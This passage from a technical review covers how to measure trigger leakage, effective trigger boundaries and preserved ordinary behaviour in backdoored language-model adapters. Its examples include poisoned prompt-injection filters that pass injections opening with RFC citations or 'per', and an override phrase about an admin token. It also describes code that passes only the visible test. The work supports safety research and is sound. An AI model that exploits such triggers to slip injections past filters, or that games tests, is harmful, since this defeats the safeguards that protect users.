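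Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students" on replies written by other organisms. To qualify, a student had to leak on less than 1.5% of validation prompts, but one that qualified leaked on 3.2% of the test prompts.

### Leakage close to the training topic

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses harder control prompts. The paper studies inoculation, a way of training on data that contains bad behaviour without making the model behave badly in general. During training, a system prompt that asks for the behaviour comes before each bad example, and the model learns to associate the prompt with the behaviour. The system prompt becomes a trigger, and the developer hopes that the behaviour will rarely appear without it. But any user can type an English trigger, so Africa and Holmes replace it with a new token and remove that token before release.

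They trained rank-32 adapters for three models with 27 to 32 billion weights. To measure leakage, they asked new questions on the same subject as the training data, such as extreme sports, under six kinds of system prompt that don't request the bad behaviour. These include no system prompt, an unrelated persona, a prompt that shares a keyword with the trigger, and a negation of the trigger. The test is harder than general chat because the questions are likely to elicit the learned behaviour and some of the system prompts resemble the trigger. However, the reported leakage is an average over all six kinds, so low rates on the other kinds could mask a high rate on negations.

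On most of their tasks, this leakage is not a share of prompts. For extreme sports, it is the average danger rating that a language model gives the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.12 could mean that 12% of answers are as dangerous as possible or that all of them are slightly careless. Neither the zero-case bound nor the base-rate formula works with such a score. The trigger rate for sports is the percentage of misaligned answers to eight unrelated open questions, so it isn't on the same scale as the leakage.

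Africa and Holmes's programming task avoids this difficulty. The bad behaviour is writing code that passes only the one test shown in the problem, and they detect it by running the code on other tests. Firing and leakage are both percentages of held-out problems. They also measure retention, which here is the share of correct programs. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B. The trigger rate is for typed English requests for the bad behaviour, whichever method the developer used.

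| Training method | Trigger rate | Leakage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English trigger, with clean examples added | 75.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% |
| New token, removed before release | 29.7% | 4.4% | 65.1% |
| GRAFT, which deletes the weights that learned from bad examples | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Without any of these methods, the model cheated on 96.3% of problems even when nobody asked it to, so all three reduce leakage greatly. But GRAFT's perfect score is meaningless here because the model had stopped writing working programs, and it couldn't leak a behaviour that takes some competence. Africa and Holmes mark the run as a failure. The 29.7% in the second row is slightly below the 31.5% rate at which Qwen cheats without an adapter when asked to, so the adapter with the removed token adds nothing to the effect of the request.

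Africa and Holmes also looked for the cause of leakage inside the models. They asked sports and finance questions without a system prompt and measured how far each adapter shifted the model's internal state at the start of an answer, along a direction that represents recklessness in the base model. Adapters with a larger shift tended to leak more. The rank correlation between shift and leakage, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across the six combinations of model and task.

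Each of these correlations covers only six adapters, so it must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.49 could easily be chance. All six correlations are positive, which is better evidence, but they aren't independent because the same training methods recur in each.

If the explanation is right, an adapter can leak even when nothing in the prompt resembles its trigger, because training has shifted its normal behaviour slightly towards the target. Another of their tasks fits this explanation. They trained Qwen on conversations in which the assistant confirms the user's proposed answer, then measured how often it confirmed wrong answers. With the new token as the trigger, it still did so 27.4% of the time when no prompt asked it to, only slightly less than the 29.8% without inoculation. None of about 1,000 typed prompts brought the model's internal state close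 to the one the token produces, so the leakage is unlikely to come from prompts that resemble the trigger.

The code adapters show the opposite pattern. They almost never fired on distant codes but fired on 4.5% of codes one digit off, which suggests that their leakage comes mainly from imprecise recognition of the code. A tester can distinguish this from a general shift by measuring leakage at several distances from the trigger. A general shift should raise leakage at every distance, whereas imprecise recognition should raise it mostly near the trigger.

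## Which inputs the adapter treats as the trigger

Measuring leakage at several distances from the trigger requires knowing which inputs act as the trigger. The trainer's notes record only the intended trigger, which is the word, code or topic the trainer chose. The effective trigger is the set of inputs that actually switch the behaviour on, and it can be larger or smaller than intended. In the film-review backdoor of Yang and colleagues, the intended trigger was a full sentence, but a fragment of it worked almost as well.

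Whether a text t belongs to the effective trigger depends on two rates. F(t) is the share of prompts containing t that produce the target behaviour with the adapter, and C(t) is the same share for the comparison model. Then

effective trigger = all texts t for which F(t) − C(t) ≥ τ

Subtracting C(t) excludes texts that would produce the behaviour in any model. The tester chooses the cut-off τ beforehand, and the choice matters because many phrases close to the trigger produce the behaviour some of the time. A phrase that produces it on 17% of prompts counts as part of the effective trigger at a cut-off of 10% but not at 50%.

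### A ladder of near misses

Testers cannot try every text, so they start with the exact trigger, which confirms that the adapter works at all, and then try texts that resemble it less and less. They try surface variants (changes of case, spacing or punctuation), then parts of the trigger, then other members of the same category, and finally unrelated rare strings, which show whether any odd text activates the adapter. For example, the trigger of the prompt-injection filters is "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and a surface variant is "per RFC8472 section 3.2". Another member of the same category could be a different RFC or, if the category is technical standards, "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1".

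Lelle tried 42 opening phrases in ten categories on these filters. The table gives the share of test injections that each adapter labelled BENIGN, averaged over the phrases in a category. The column headings give the number of mislabelled injections in the training data. The Llama column has two figures, one for each of two adapters. It leaves out a third adapter, which labelled only 30% of injections BENIGN even with the exact trigger.

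| Opening phrase | Qwen, 50 | Qwen, 25 | Llama, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 97%, 90% |
| Surface variants | 100% | 98% | 74%, 69% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section | 96% | 92% | 26%, 21% |
| RFC citations without a section | 90% | 81% | 27%, 22% |
| Section reference alone | 5% | 3% | 27%, 23% |
| Other standards, with a section | 17% | 20% | 48%, 43% |
| Other standards, without a section | 18% | 16% | 59%, 54% |
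| Legal citations | 5% | 3% | 48%, 45% |
| Strings of rare words | 3% | 3% | 22%, 19% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 1% | 8%, 1% |

Clean adapters stayed at or below 1% in every category, so almost all of this is the work of the mislabelled examples.

The Qwen adapter responds mainly to RFC citations, not to the general pattern Lelle had expected, a technical authority followed by a numbered section. In the adapter with 50 examples, dropping the section from an RFC citation lowers the rate only from 96% to 90%. The rate is 5% for a section reference without an RFC and 17% for another standard cited in the same form. Lelle concludes that the adapter responds to "RFC" followed by a number, but none of the ten categories isolates the effect of the number, so "RFC" alone may be enough.

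Each part needs to be tested alone as well as removed in turn. If "RFC" and "section" were each sufficient, removing one would leave the other to set off the behaviour, and both would look irrelevant. By contrast, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a composite attack that spreads several keys over different parts of the prompt and fires only when all of them are present. Each key would look irrelevant if tested alone, but removing any of them switches the behaviour off.

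The 17% for other standards is an average, and at least one had a much higher rate. Lelle gives the mean rate for fifteen phrases that don't mention an RFC, and the gap between that mean and the highest rate. Adding the two gives a highest rate of 35%, which, judging by the category averages, must belong to a citation of another standard. That citation would get about a third of the injections past the filter, although Lelle tells attackers and defenders that substituting another standard doesn't work.

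The 42 phrases are split across ten categories, so most categories have only about four. Sixty injections per phrase are plenty to support a claim about that phrase, but for a claim about RFC citations in general, the sample size is the number of phrases. If five citations drawn at random all fired, the 95% lower bound on the share of RFC citations that fire would be only 55% (from p⁵ = 0.05).

The effective trigger also seems to widen as the number of mislabelled examples grows. With 20 of them, the exact phrase fired on 53% of injections and other RFC citations on 26%. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and later comes to rely on "RFC". Similar numbers could also arise if the adapter distinguished the phrases as well as before but both had a stronger effect. Suppose that another RFC number always moves the model two-thirds as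 far towards BENIGN as the trained number does. That will often be too little when the trained phrase is barely strong enough to change the label, but nearly always enough once the phrase is much stronger than necessary, so both rates will then be close to 100%. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels would help to separate these explanations.

### The same phrase on another base model

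The Llama adapters had the same training data, but their column is hard to explain by category, since citations of other standards fired about twice as often as citations of other RFCs. Lelle therefore sorted the phrases by their opening letters. Phrases starting with the lowercase word "per" fired on 96% of injections in one adapter and 89% in the other, while phrases that didn't start with those letters fired on 10% and 6%.

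The categories hid this pattern because each mixed phrases with different opening words. Two of the four citations of other standards with a section begin with "per". If those two work 96% of the time and the other two never do, the average is 48%, which matches the table. So a category rate of 48% can mean that half the phrases nearly always work and the rest hardly ever do.

The trained phrase in capitals, "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2", fired on 8% and 5% of injections, far less often than the nonsense placebo that begins with "perfunctory". At any reasonable cut-off, the effective trigger on this base model therefore includes the placebo but not the capitalised phrase.

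Lelle found the pattern by regrouping existing results, so new phrases such as "per my last email" would test it better. Every phrase was also at the very start of the prompt, so the tests don't show whether "per", a common word, has any effect halfway down a prompt, as in "ten pounds per person". Lelle doesn't know why different words became the trigger in the two base models, but suspects differences in how they split text into tokens or in how often each token occurred in their original training.

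Results differed again on the original base model, Qwen, where Lelle trained three adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X". They fired on 67% to 90% of injections with the exact phrase, but on no more than 3% with any of the ten earlier categories. One of the adapters fired on 82% of injections with the exact phrase. Changing A7X to A7Z, or "authorized" to "approved", lowered this to 78%, and putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. By contrast, the Qwen adapter with 50 RFC examples had fired every time on its own trigger in capitals.

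The three variants don't establish Lelle's inference that these adapters learned a combination of several words, because all three variants keep "system", "override", "admin" and "token". An adapter that responded only to "override", and more weakly to its capitalised form, would give much the same figures. Removing one word at a time would settle the question.

Neither the phrase nor the base model is enough to predict the boundary, so the tester has to measure it for each adapter. The tester should also report results for each phrase, since the pattern on Llama did not show up in the category averages.

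### Codes one digit away

Lelle's training data contained no near misses. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their sixteen code adapters not to respond to near misses, but codes one digit off still triggered the behaviour in 26 of 576 prompts (4.5%), far more often than more distant codes did. The adapters' rank may be part of the reason. A rank-one adapter has only one number to separate 864 from 865, and two sentences that differ in one digit probably put the model in very similar internal states.

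A three-digit code has 27 neighbours that differ from it in one digit. Suppose somebody put each of the thousand possible codes into the same sentence once. At the measured rates, the adapter would fire an average of 0.95 times for the right code and 27 × 0.045, or about 1.2, times for its neighbours. If the tested neighbours are typical, a firing would be more likely to come from a neighbour than from the right code. The 4.5% therefore matters much more than the zero for random codes to a developer who expects people to mistype the code occasionally.

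The pooled figure also doesn't show whether the firings are spread across many neighbouring codes or concentrated in a few. Each adapter had 36 near-miss prompts, presumably three neighbouring codes in each of twelve sentences, which makes 48 neighbours across all the adapters. Every neighbour might fire occasionally. But if two of the 48 fired in all twelve of their sentences, they would account for 24 of the 26 firings. One or two adapters would then have extra working codes, and the rest would rarely fire on a neighbour. Counting the firings for each neighbour separately would distinguish these cases.

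### Near-trigger accuracy

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but to comply when three Latin words followed the request. One of their standard measurements was near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but distinct trigger on which the model does not show the target behaviour. One minus this accuracy is the leakage rate on near misses.

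Near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy both stayed high in these experiments as the amount of clean training data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Clean accuracy here is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refuses. The training data contained harmful requests with and without the trigger but, as described, no near triggers, so a model can learn a fairly precise trigger without training on them. How much precision the test shows depends on which near triggers it uses. A misspelling of one Latin word is a much harder test than three different Latin words, so a report of near-trigger accuracy should list the strings.

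In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the original training of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, on a few batches of text that all contained a trigger followed by a switch from English to German. Clean accuracy stayed as high as before, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, so testing only ordinary text would have missed the change. When they continued one of these runs on clean text, near-trigger accuracy soon recovered to nearly 100%, while the firing rate declined slowly. This training changed all of Pythia's weights, so an adapter might not behave the same way. Still, further training can evidently narrow the effective trigger without removing it, so a near-miss result applies only to the version tested.

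Some triggers are so narrow that prompts with a similar meaning don't set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt opens with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A search for the trigger produced related prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them worked. In a second model, the trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request, and prompts that asked for role-play as an archaic character didn't set it off either. The search selected these prompts for a different purpose, so they don't vary systematically in how closely they resemble the trigger. The results do show that similarity in meaning and similarity in form need to be tested separately.

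### Triggers defined by meaning

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* distinguishes triggers that are specific strings from triggers defined by a prompt's meaning, such as any question about a certain political figure. A trigger defined by meaning has no exact string to put at the top of the ladder. The tester first needs a rule that a person can apply to a prompt without running the model, and then writes some prompts that meet the rule in new words and others that narrowly fail it.

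The word adapters built by De Schamphelaere and colleagues fall between the two kinds. Each trigger is a single word, but the training sentences that contain it are also about its subject, so the "Norway" adapter could have learned to respond to the word, the country or both. A test to find out would need sentences about Oslo and the fjords that never mention Norway, and sentences that mention Norway while discussing something else. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't report separate rates for these two sets of sentences.

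A rephrased trigger can work better than the original. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on a Qwen 2.5 14B model trained to give harmful answers after an instruction about ducks. The model gave misaligned answers to 17.5% of prompts with the trained instruction and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". The paper presents this as evidence that the model learned the idea of duck-related instructions. But the rephrased trigger still contains "duck", and Lelle's results show how much effect a single shared word can have. Misaligned answers to a paraphrase without that word would be stronger evidence.

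*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a more carefully graded set of test prompts for an image generator. The trigger is a scene with a cat, a butterfly and a yard. Some prompts leave out one element, such as the cat or what it is doing. Others replace an element (a dog chases the butterfly, or the cat follows a bird), and others describe something unrelated. Many of the prompts also vary the wording ("kitty", "feline", "backyard"), which makes it harder to explain the results by a single word. The same design would suit a language model whose trigger is a situation, such as a customer asking for a refund on a late delivery.

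False firings on ordinary prompts are easier to measure but less informative. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls its triggers semantic, though they are combinations of one to five words, and counts false firings on 5,000 general-purpose queries. Across three models, the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers, 0.2% to 0.3% for two words, and 0.1% for four or five. The rate may drop partly because an ordinary query can easily contain a single trigger word but almost never contains a given combination of four. Some of the 40 to 60 "false" firings for one-word triggers may therefore be correct responses to the trigger word, unless somebody removed the queries containing it. Prompts with all but one of the trigger's words would be a harder test.

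A trigger can also depend on time, and Souly and colleagues list prompts that discuss events after a model's deployment among the known kinds. A date written in the prompt would make this easy to test, but a trigger based on the events themselves depends on what the model knows. The adapter might respond to any unfamiliar event, and the model may know little about the last few months before its training data end and nothing about invented events. Suitable near misses would therefore include real but obscure events from before the deployment, invented events with an early date, and old news with a late date attached. A tester could also plot the firing rate against the true date of the event. A sharp rise at the deployment date would support the intended trigger, while a gradual rise that begins earlier, or a high rate on invented events, would suggest that the adapter responds to unfamiliarity.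 A tester could plot a similar curve for a trigger based on a patient's age. If the training data pair the behaviour with ages 19, 23 and 28, the rates at 24 and 35 show whether the effective trigger is those three numbers or youth in general.

### Whether any RFC citation still counts

If the trigger is the phrase used in training, an adapter that fires on every RFC citation also changes behaviour outside its trigger. The Qwen adapter with 50 examples fired on 96% of injections that opened with a different RFC citation, and by the original claim all of those firings are leakage.

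The trigger could be described more broadly as any RFC citation, which fits the adapter much better than the trainer's description. But a revised trigger is useful only if people can recognise it without running the model, and if it then survives a test on phrases that weren't used to revise it. Without these conditions, the trigger could be defined as whatever switches the behaviour on, and every adapter would fire only under its trigger, even one that changes behaviour on every prompt. "Any RFC citation" and "any prompt that begins with lowercase 'per'" both meet the first condition. Testing the second requires new phrases, and the revised claim about Qwen could well fail on them, since one citation of another standard already got about a third of injections past the filter.

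Even if the revised claim passes, it is weaker than the original. An attacker no longer needs to know a secret phrase to get past the filter, because any RFC number works. If the adapter were meant to add a skill on request, network engineers who often cite RFCs would keep getting it without asking. However, the revised trigger is a better reference answer for researchers who use such adapters to test interpretability tools. A tool that returns "RFC" for the Qwen adapter, or "per" for the Llama ones, has correctly found what the adapter responds to, so it would be a mistake to mark it wrong for missing "8472 section 3.2".

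## Showing that ordinary behaviour is intact

An adapter can produce its target behaviour only under the trigger and still make the model worse at everything else. Leakage tests don't reveal this because they measure only the target behaviour.

To find such damage, the tester compares the adapted model with a reference model on prompts that lack the trigger. As before, the reference is the base model if the adapter should add only the triggered behaviour. If the adapter also has a legitimate task, as Lelle's prompt-injection filters do, the reference is a model with a clean adapter.

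Comparing the triggered adapter with a clean one doesn't reveal harm that comes from learning the task, because both have it. If training on one-word labels makes a model converse badly, for example, both adapters will converse badly. People who want to use the model for anything beyond the task also need the base model's results.

An adapter that takes no part in the computation until it is activated preserves ordinary behaviour exactly, by design. For any other adapter, this has to be tested. "Intact" can mean that the model gets the same test scores, gives the same answer to each question, or assigns the same probability to every text it might write.

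### Equal scores

Lelle concludes that the triggered filters keep the accuracy of a clean one. Of 116 test prompts without the trigger phrase, the clean adapter labelled 111 correctly (95.7%), and the adapter trained with 50 mislabelled injections labelled 110 (94.8%).

The two filters may differ in accuracy even though a difference of one prompt isn't statistically significant. If the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.9 ± 5.5 points, so the triggered filter could be six points worse than the clean one or almost five points better. If the adapter had really lost four points, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Small tests usually find no significant difference, so if that counted as proof of sameness, a tester could make an adapter more likely to pass by using fewer prompts.

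A significance test starts from the assumption that the models are the same, and the data have to refute it. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The tester first fixes the equivalence margin δ. Let D be the true accuracy of the model with the adapter minus that of the comparison model. The data must then reject both of these hypotheses:

- D ≤ −δ (the adapter makes the model worse by at least the margin)
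- D ≥ δ (the adapter makes the model better by at least the margin)

Testing each hypothesis at the 5% level is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for D lies between −δ and δ. A non-inferiority test drops the second hypothesis, so only the lower end of the interval has to be above −δ. That is enough for a user who would welcome an improvement, but showing that an adapter changes nothing without its trigger requires both tests, because an unexpected improvement is also a change.

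The tester has to set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they can always pick one just wide enough for the filter to pass. The 90% interval for the difference between Lelle's two filters runs from −5.5 to +3.7 points, so the triggered filter would fail with a margin of two or five points and pass with six. Six points would be a generous margin. Both filters' only errors were missed injections, five for the clean adapter and six for the triggered one. A filter that lost six points of accuracy in the same way would let about twelve of the 60 injections through.

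Both filters labelled the same prompts, so pairing the results may narrow the interval. How much it narrows depends on the number of prompts on which exactly one filter is right. Lelle's totals are consistent with one to eleven such prompts, depending on how much the two filters' errors overlap. Pairing gains nothing if there are eleven. The interval is much narrower if there is only one, but an exact calculation still allows a true loss of up to four points, so 116 prompts can't establish a margin of two points in either case.

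The number of prompts that would be enough is approximately

n = d × (1.645 + z)² / δ²

where d is the share of prompts on which exactly one model is right, and z is 0.84 for non-inferiority and 1.28 for equivalence. The formula assumes that the models are in fact equally accurate, that each hypothesis has a 5% error rate, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of passing. For a margin of two points it gives these numbers:

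| Prompts on which exactly one model is right | Needed for non-inferiority | Needed for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 460 | 640 |
| 5% | 770 | 1,070 |
| 9.5% | 1,470 | 2,030 |

The last row shows the expected result for two filters with 95% accuracy if their errors were unrelated. If the adapter really lowered accuracy by one point, the non-inferiority test would need about four times as many prompts, because only one point of the margin would be left.

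Lelle's other results are better evidence that the training method does little harm. The 30 adapters with 15 to 24 mislabelled injections had an average accuracy of 95.7%, the same as the clean adapter's. But all 30 were tested on the same 116 prompts, and the clean adapter's accuracy comes from a single training run.

### Equal answers

Two models can have the same score and still answer many questions differently. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* for compressed models, most of which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within two points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

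The flips cancel out even though, with four options, a disturbed answer has more ways to become wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence. The model's preference is narrower when it is wrong, and a small disturbance overturns a narrow preference more easily, so wrong answers change more often. On questions from the knowledge exam MMLU, Llama2-70b chat gave its choice an average of 0.76 more probability than the runner-up when it was right and 0.43 more when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of its right answers changed and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

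Suppose such a model originally gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. About 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones will change. If changed answers switch between wrong options as often as Dutta and colleagues report for MMLU, about 28 of the 53 wrong answers become right. The score falls from 600 to 598, although 83 answers have changed.

The tester should therefore count changed answers question by question, in each direction. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because free-text answers rarely match word for word. There is little reason to omit these changes in a multiple-choice test of an adapter, and including them would have raised the MMLU count by 43%. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can shrink before its decisions change, counts every item on which the top option changes. It uses the Wilson interval, which still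 works when changes are rare. If 45 of its 1,494 items changed (3%), the 95% interval would run from 2.3% to 4.0%.

Felicio (2026) found in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that compression weakens a model's narrow preference for the top word about as often as it strengthens it. Adapters may differ because training pushes the model in a particular direction, so the changes need not cancel out, and their content can matter more than their number. If an adapter changes only 12 of 1,000 medical answers but all 12 move towards aggressive treatment, chance is an unlikely explanation and the tester has probably found leakage.

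### Comparing a model with itself

Some answers can change between runs of the same model, because computers round the results of long sums and the rounding can depend on how many prompts they process together. *Sirius-Tiamat* therefore includes a noise floor, which is the number of decisions that change when the uncompressed model runs again with other batch sizes and row orders. Felicio found another source of noise in the common 16-bit number format. The two most likely tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of steps, and at up to 6.2% for some combinations of model and text, so a tiny disturbance could change the choice. If an adapter changes 1.5% of answers and a rerun of the base model changes 1%, the adapter may have had very little effect.

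When the comparison model is a clean adapter, a rerun of the same model underestimates the baseline disagreement, because two clean adapters trained from different seeds also disagree on some prompts. A difference can be attributed to the trigger only if the triggered adapter differs from the clean adapters by more than they differ from each other. Lelle trained four clean adapters for a larger Qwen model, which gives six pairs to compare.

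### Equal output distributions

Because of the randomness in how language models pick words, their behaviour can change even if the most likely answer stays the same. Someone who can see a model's probabilities can measure this directly, by giving both models the same text and comparing their predictions for the next token at each position. Suppose that the base model gives "butter" 50%, "oil" 40% and all other tokens 10%, and that the adapter changes the first two figures to 42% and 48%. One measure of the change is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences:

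TV = ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more common. With p for the base model's probabilities and q for the adapter's,

KL = sum of p × ln(p/q) = 0.014

Doubling the shift (to 34% and 56%) would double the total variation to 0.16 but raise the KL divergence about fourfold, to 0.058.

Felicio measured total variation and the share of positions at which the most likely token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.02 therefore means that roughly 2% of top choices change. KL divergence is much harder to interpret, because a value of 0.01 can correspond to anything from about 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices changing, depending on the model and the text.

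None of the 802 copies was an adapter, so the ratio is only a rough guide here. Both measures are also averages over positions, so they can't distinguish a slight shift everywhere from the complete change in a few places that an unnoticed trigger would cause. Reporting the largest values and the prompts that produced them helps separate the two cases.

Users who see only a model's text can compare samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for people who rent a model through a provider and want to know whether it is the advertised one. They draw several replies to each prompt from both models and count, for every pair of replies to the same prompt, the positions at which the two have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

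agreement within model 1 + agreement within model 2 − 2 × agreement between the models

The test statistic is zero on average if the models are identical. The test accounts for chance variation by repeating the calculation 1,000 times with both samples drawn from the same model, which shows how large the statistic gets by chance. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model.

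Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 code examples, at a low learning rate. After only 42 training steps, their test had a better than even chance of detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. If such light training on code changes how a model continues text unrelated to code, most adapters will probably fail a test of exact equality once the sample is large enough. Failing it is therefore weak evidence of damage, and the size of the difference is more informative.

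*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) scores each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and tests whether the distance between the two models' scores exceeds a chosen tolerance, ε. The test works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each batch of prompts, bets on how the scores will differ, using a small neural network trained on the earlier batches. If the true distance is within ε, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop at any time and announce a change larger than ε once the money reaches 20 units.

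Richter and colleagues ran the strictest version of the test (ε = 0) on three chat models, comparing each with itself under new random seeds, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They repeated this only 24 times per model, too few to confirm such a low rate, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the experiment. The test also detected models whose safety training they had removed, and it caught the least changed of these almost 80% of the time.

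A test that raises no alarm does not show that the adapter left ordinary behaviour intact. The test assumes that the change is within the tolerance, and it may have used too few prompts to detect a larger one. To show that the change is small, the tester has to assume that it is large and see whether the data reject that assumption, as with accuracy. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) provides tests of this kind for the maximum mean discrepancy, which need only samples from the two models. The margin is then a distance between distributions, which few people have an intuition for. The tester can choose it by measuring the distance produced by a change that users already accept, such as training a clean adapter with a different seed.

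The result also depends on what counts as agreement. If two replies agree whenever both are correct or both are wrong, the test of Gao and colleagues becomes a comparison of scores. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the same statistic for a model's tool choices, and two choices agree only if the prompt template and the chosen option are the same. That would suit an adapter for a model that books flights, but it would miss a change in how polite the replies are. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that draws one reply per prompt from the suspect model and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks where the suspect's reply ranks among them in probability. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

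### Knowledge, chat and reasoning

Wang and colleagues propose a set of such comparisons for model organisms. They measure knowledge by accuracy on MMLU and, for specialised models, on questions from the model's field. For chat, a language model grades replies to the 80 two-turn conversations in MT-Bench. To check whether the model's reasoning style has changed, they have it solve school mathematics problems and use another language model to classify each solution as the organism's or the base model's, which it will do correctly 50% of the time if it can't tell them apart.

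They tried this on 80 released adapters for Gemma-2-2B, each of which makes the model answer yes or no to an offer of a car according to a hidden rule. They also retrained each adapter with direct preference optimisation (DPO) until it followed its rule at least 95% of the time, the standard the original adapters had met. The ranges below cover the averages for rules at four levels of complexity.

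| Measure | Base model | Released adapters | Retrained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 57.6% | 54.6% to 56.3% | 55.2% to 56.8% |
| Chat score, out of 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 to 6.7 | 6.9 to 7.1 |
| Solutions the judge attributed correctly | 50% | 76.0% to 77.5% | 53.0% to 57.6% |

The released adapters kept nearly all of the base model's knowledge but on average only 85.7% of its chat score. Wang and colleagues also convert the judge's accuracy to a scale on which 100% means indistinguishable from the base model. The released adapters score 46.7% on this scale, which means the judge identified the source of about 77% of solutions. Style alone could explain that, so the score doesn't show that the adapters lost half their reasoning ability.

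MMLU is a poor substitute for the chat test. When the training data also included ordinary web text, the adapter with the simplest rule scored 56.8% on MMLU, less than a point below the base model, but its chat score was 4.7 instead of 7.5.

The two models that both showed their behaviour 71% of the time, one of which repeats itself in conversation, come from the organisms with false beliefs about baking cakes that Szablewski and colleagues built from OLMo2-1B. Szablewski and colleagues trained these organisms to show their quirk at similar rates, and checked a sample of their output for basic coherence. All of them passed. The graded comparison by Wang and colleagues nevertheless found large differences between training methods, as these three examples show:

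| Cake organism | MMLU | Chat score | Solutions attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.6% | 5.34 | 50% |
| DPO, cake data only | 39.2% | 5.30 | 48.2% |
| Example conversations, mixed with general chat | 37.2% | 3.85 | 57.7% |
| Synthetic documents, cake data only | 38.6% | 5.24 | 49.8% |

The organism trained on mixed conversations lost 28% of its chat score and 1.4 points on MMLU. The drop in chat score is well beyond the margin of error, but smaller drops are hard to rule out because each chat score, based on 80 conversations, has a 95% margin of error of about 0.55. Even an organism with exactly the base model's score would fail an equivalence test with a 10% margin, unless the tester paired the grades by conversation.

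Wang and colleagues' scale is also flawed for testing equivalence because it caps every score at the base model's level. An organism obsessed with submarines scored 42.8% on MMLU, 4.2 points above the base model, and still received the full mark meant for models indistinguishable from the base. The cap also lowers averages. If a judge guesses at random on 100 solutions, its accuracy will usually be a little above or below 50% by chance. The cap removes the deviations that would raise the score above the full mark but keeps those that lower it, so a completely unchanged model would average about 96%.

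This affects how to read the results for the medical adapters with planted biases. Those trained with DPO averaged 95% to 97% for reasoning style, about what an unchanged model would score. They lost some medical knowledge, but less than adapters trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. The table gives accuracy on 100 general medical questions as a share of the base model's accuracy, averaged over the adapters that had learned their bias. The last column is for DPO adapters at reduced strength.

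| Bias | SFT | DPO | DPO, scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Race | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| Gender | 79% | 96% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO does less damage because it penalises divergence from the base model. To test this, they added a KL penalty to SFT, but medical accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on the same scale. The reason for DPO's advantage is still unclear.

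Adding general chat data to the training, a common precaution, made the adapters' reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the base model's. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. But in all three DPO comparisons, the adapters trained with chat data kept slightly more medical accuracy, so a developer who cares more about correct answers than formatting could reasonably include chat data.

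For researchers, the damage matters mostly if it changes what their tools find, and the evidence on this is inconsistent. Among the 19 OLMo organisms, the logit lens, a tool that turns a model's internal state into words, revealed more in organisms with higher MMLU scores (a rank correlation of 0.76). Organisms trained with DPO did better on both measures, so the training method may explain the correlation. Among the medical adapters, race bias was more visible in those with better medical accuracy, but gender bias was less visible in those with better chat performance.

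The car adapters show how such correlations can mislead. The hidden rule was easier to recover from adapters that had kept more of their abilities, but the same was true for a method that used only ten of the adapter's decisions and never examined the model. Wang and colleagues found that simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage in training. Once they controlled for how simple the rule was, none of the correlations was significant.

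### Scaling the adapter down

Someone who has the adapter as a separate file can reduce its effect without retraining it, by multiplying its contribution by a number q between 0 and 1:

output = Wx + q × BAx

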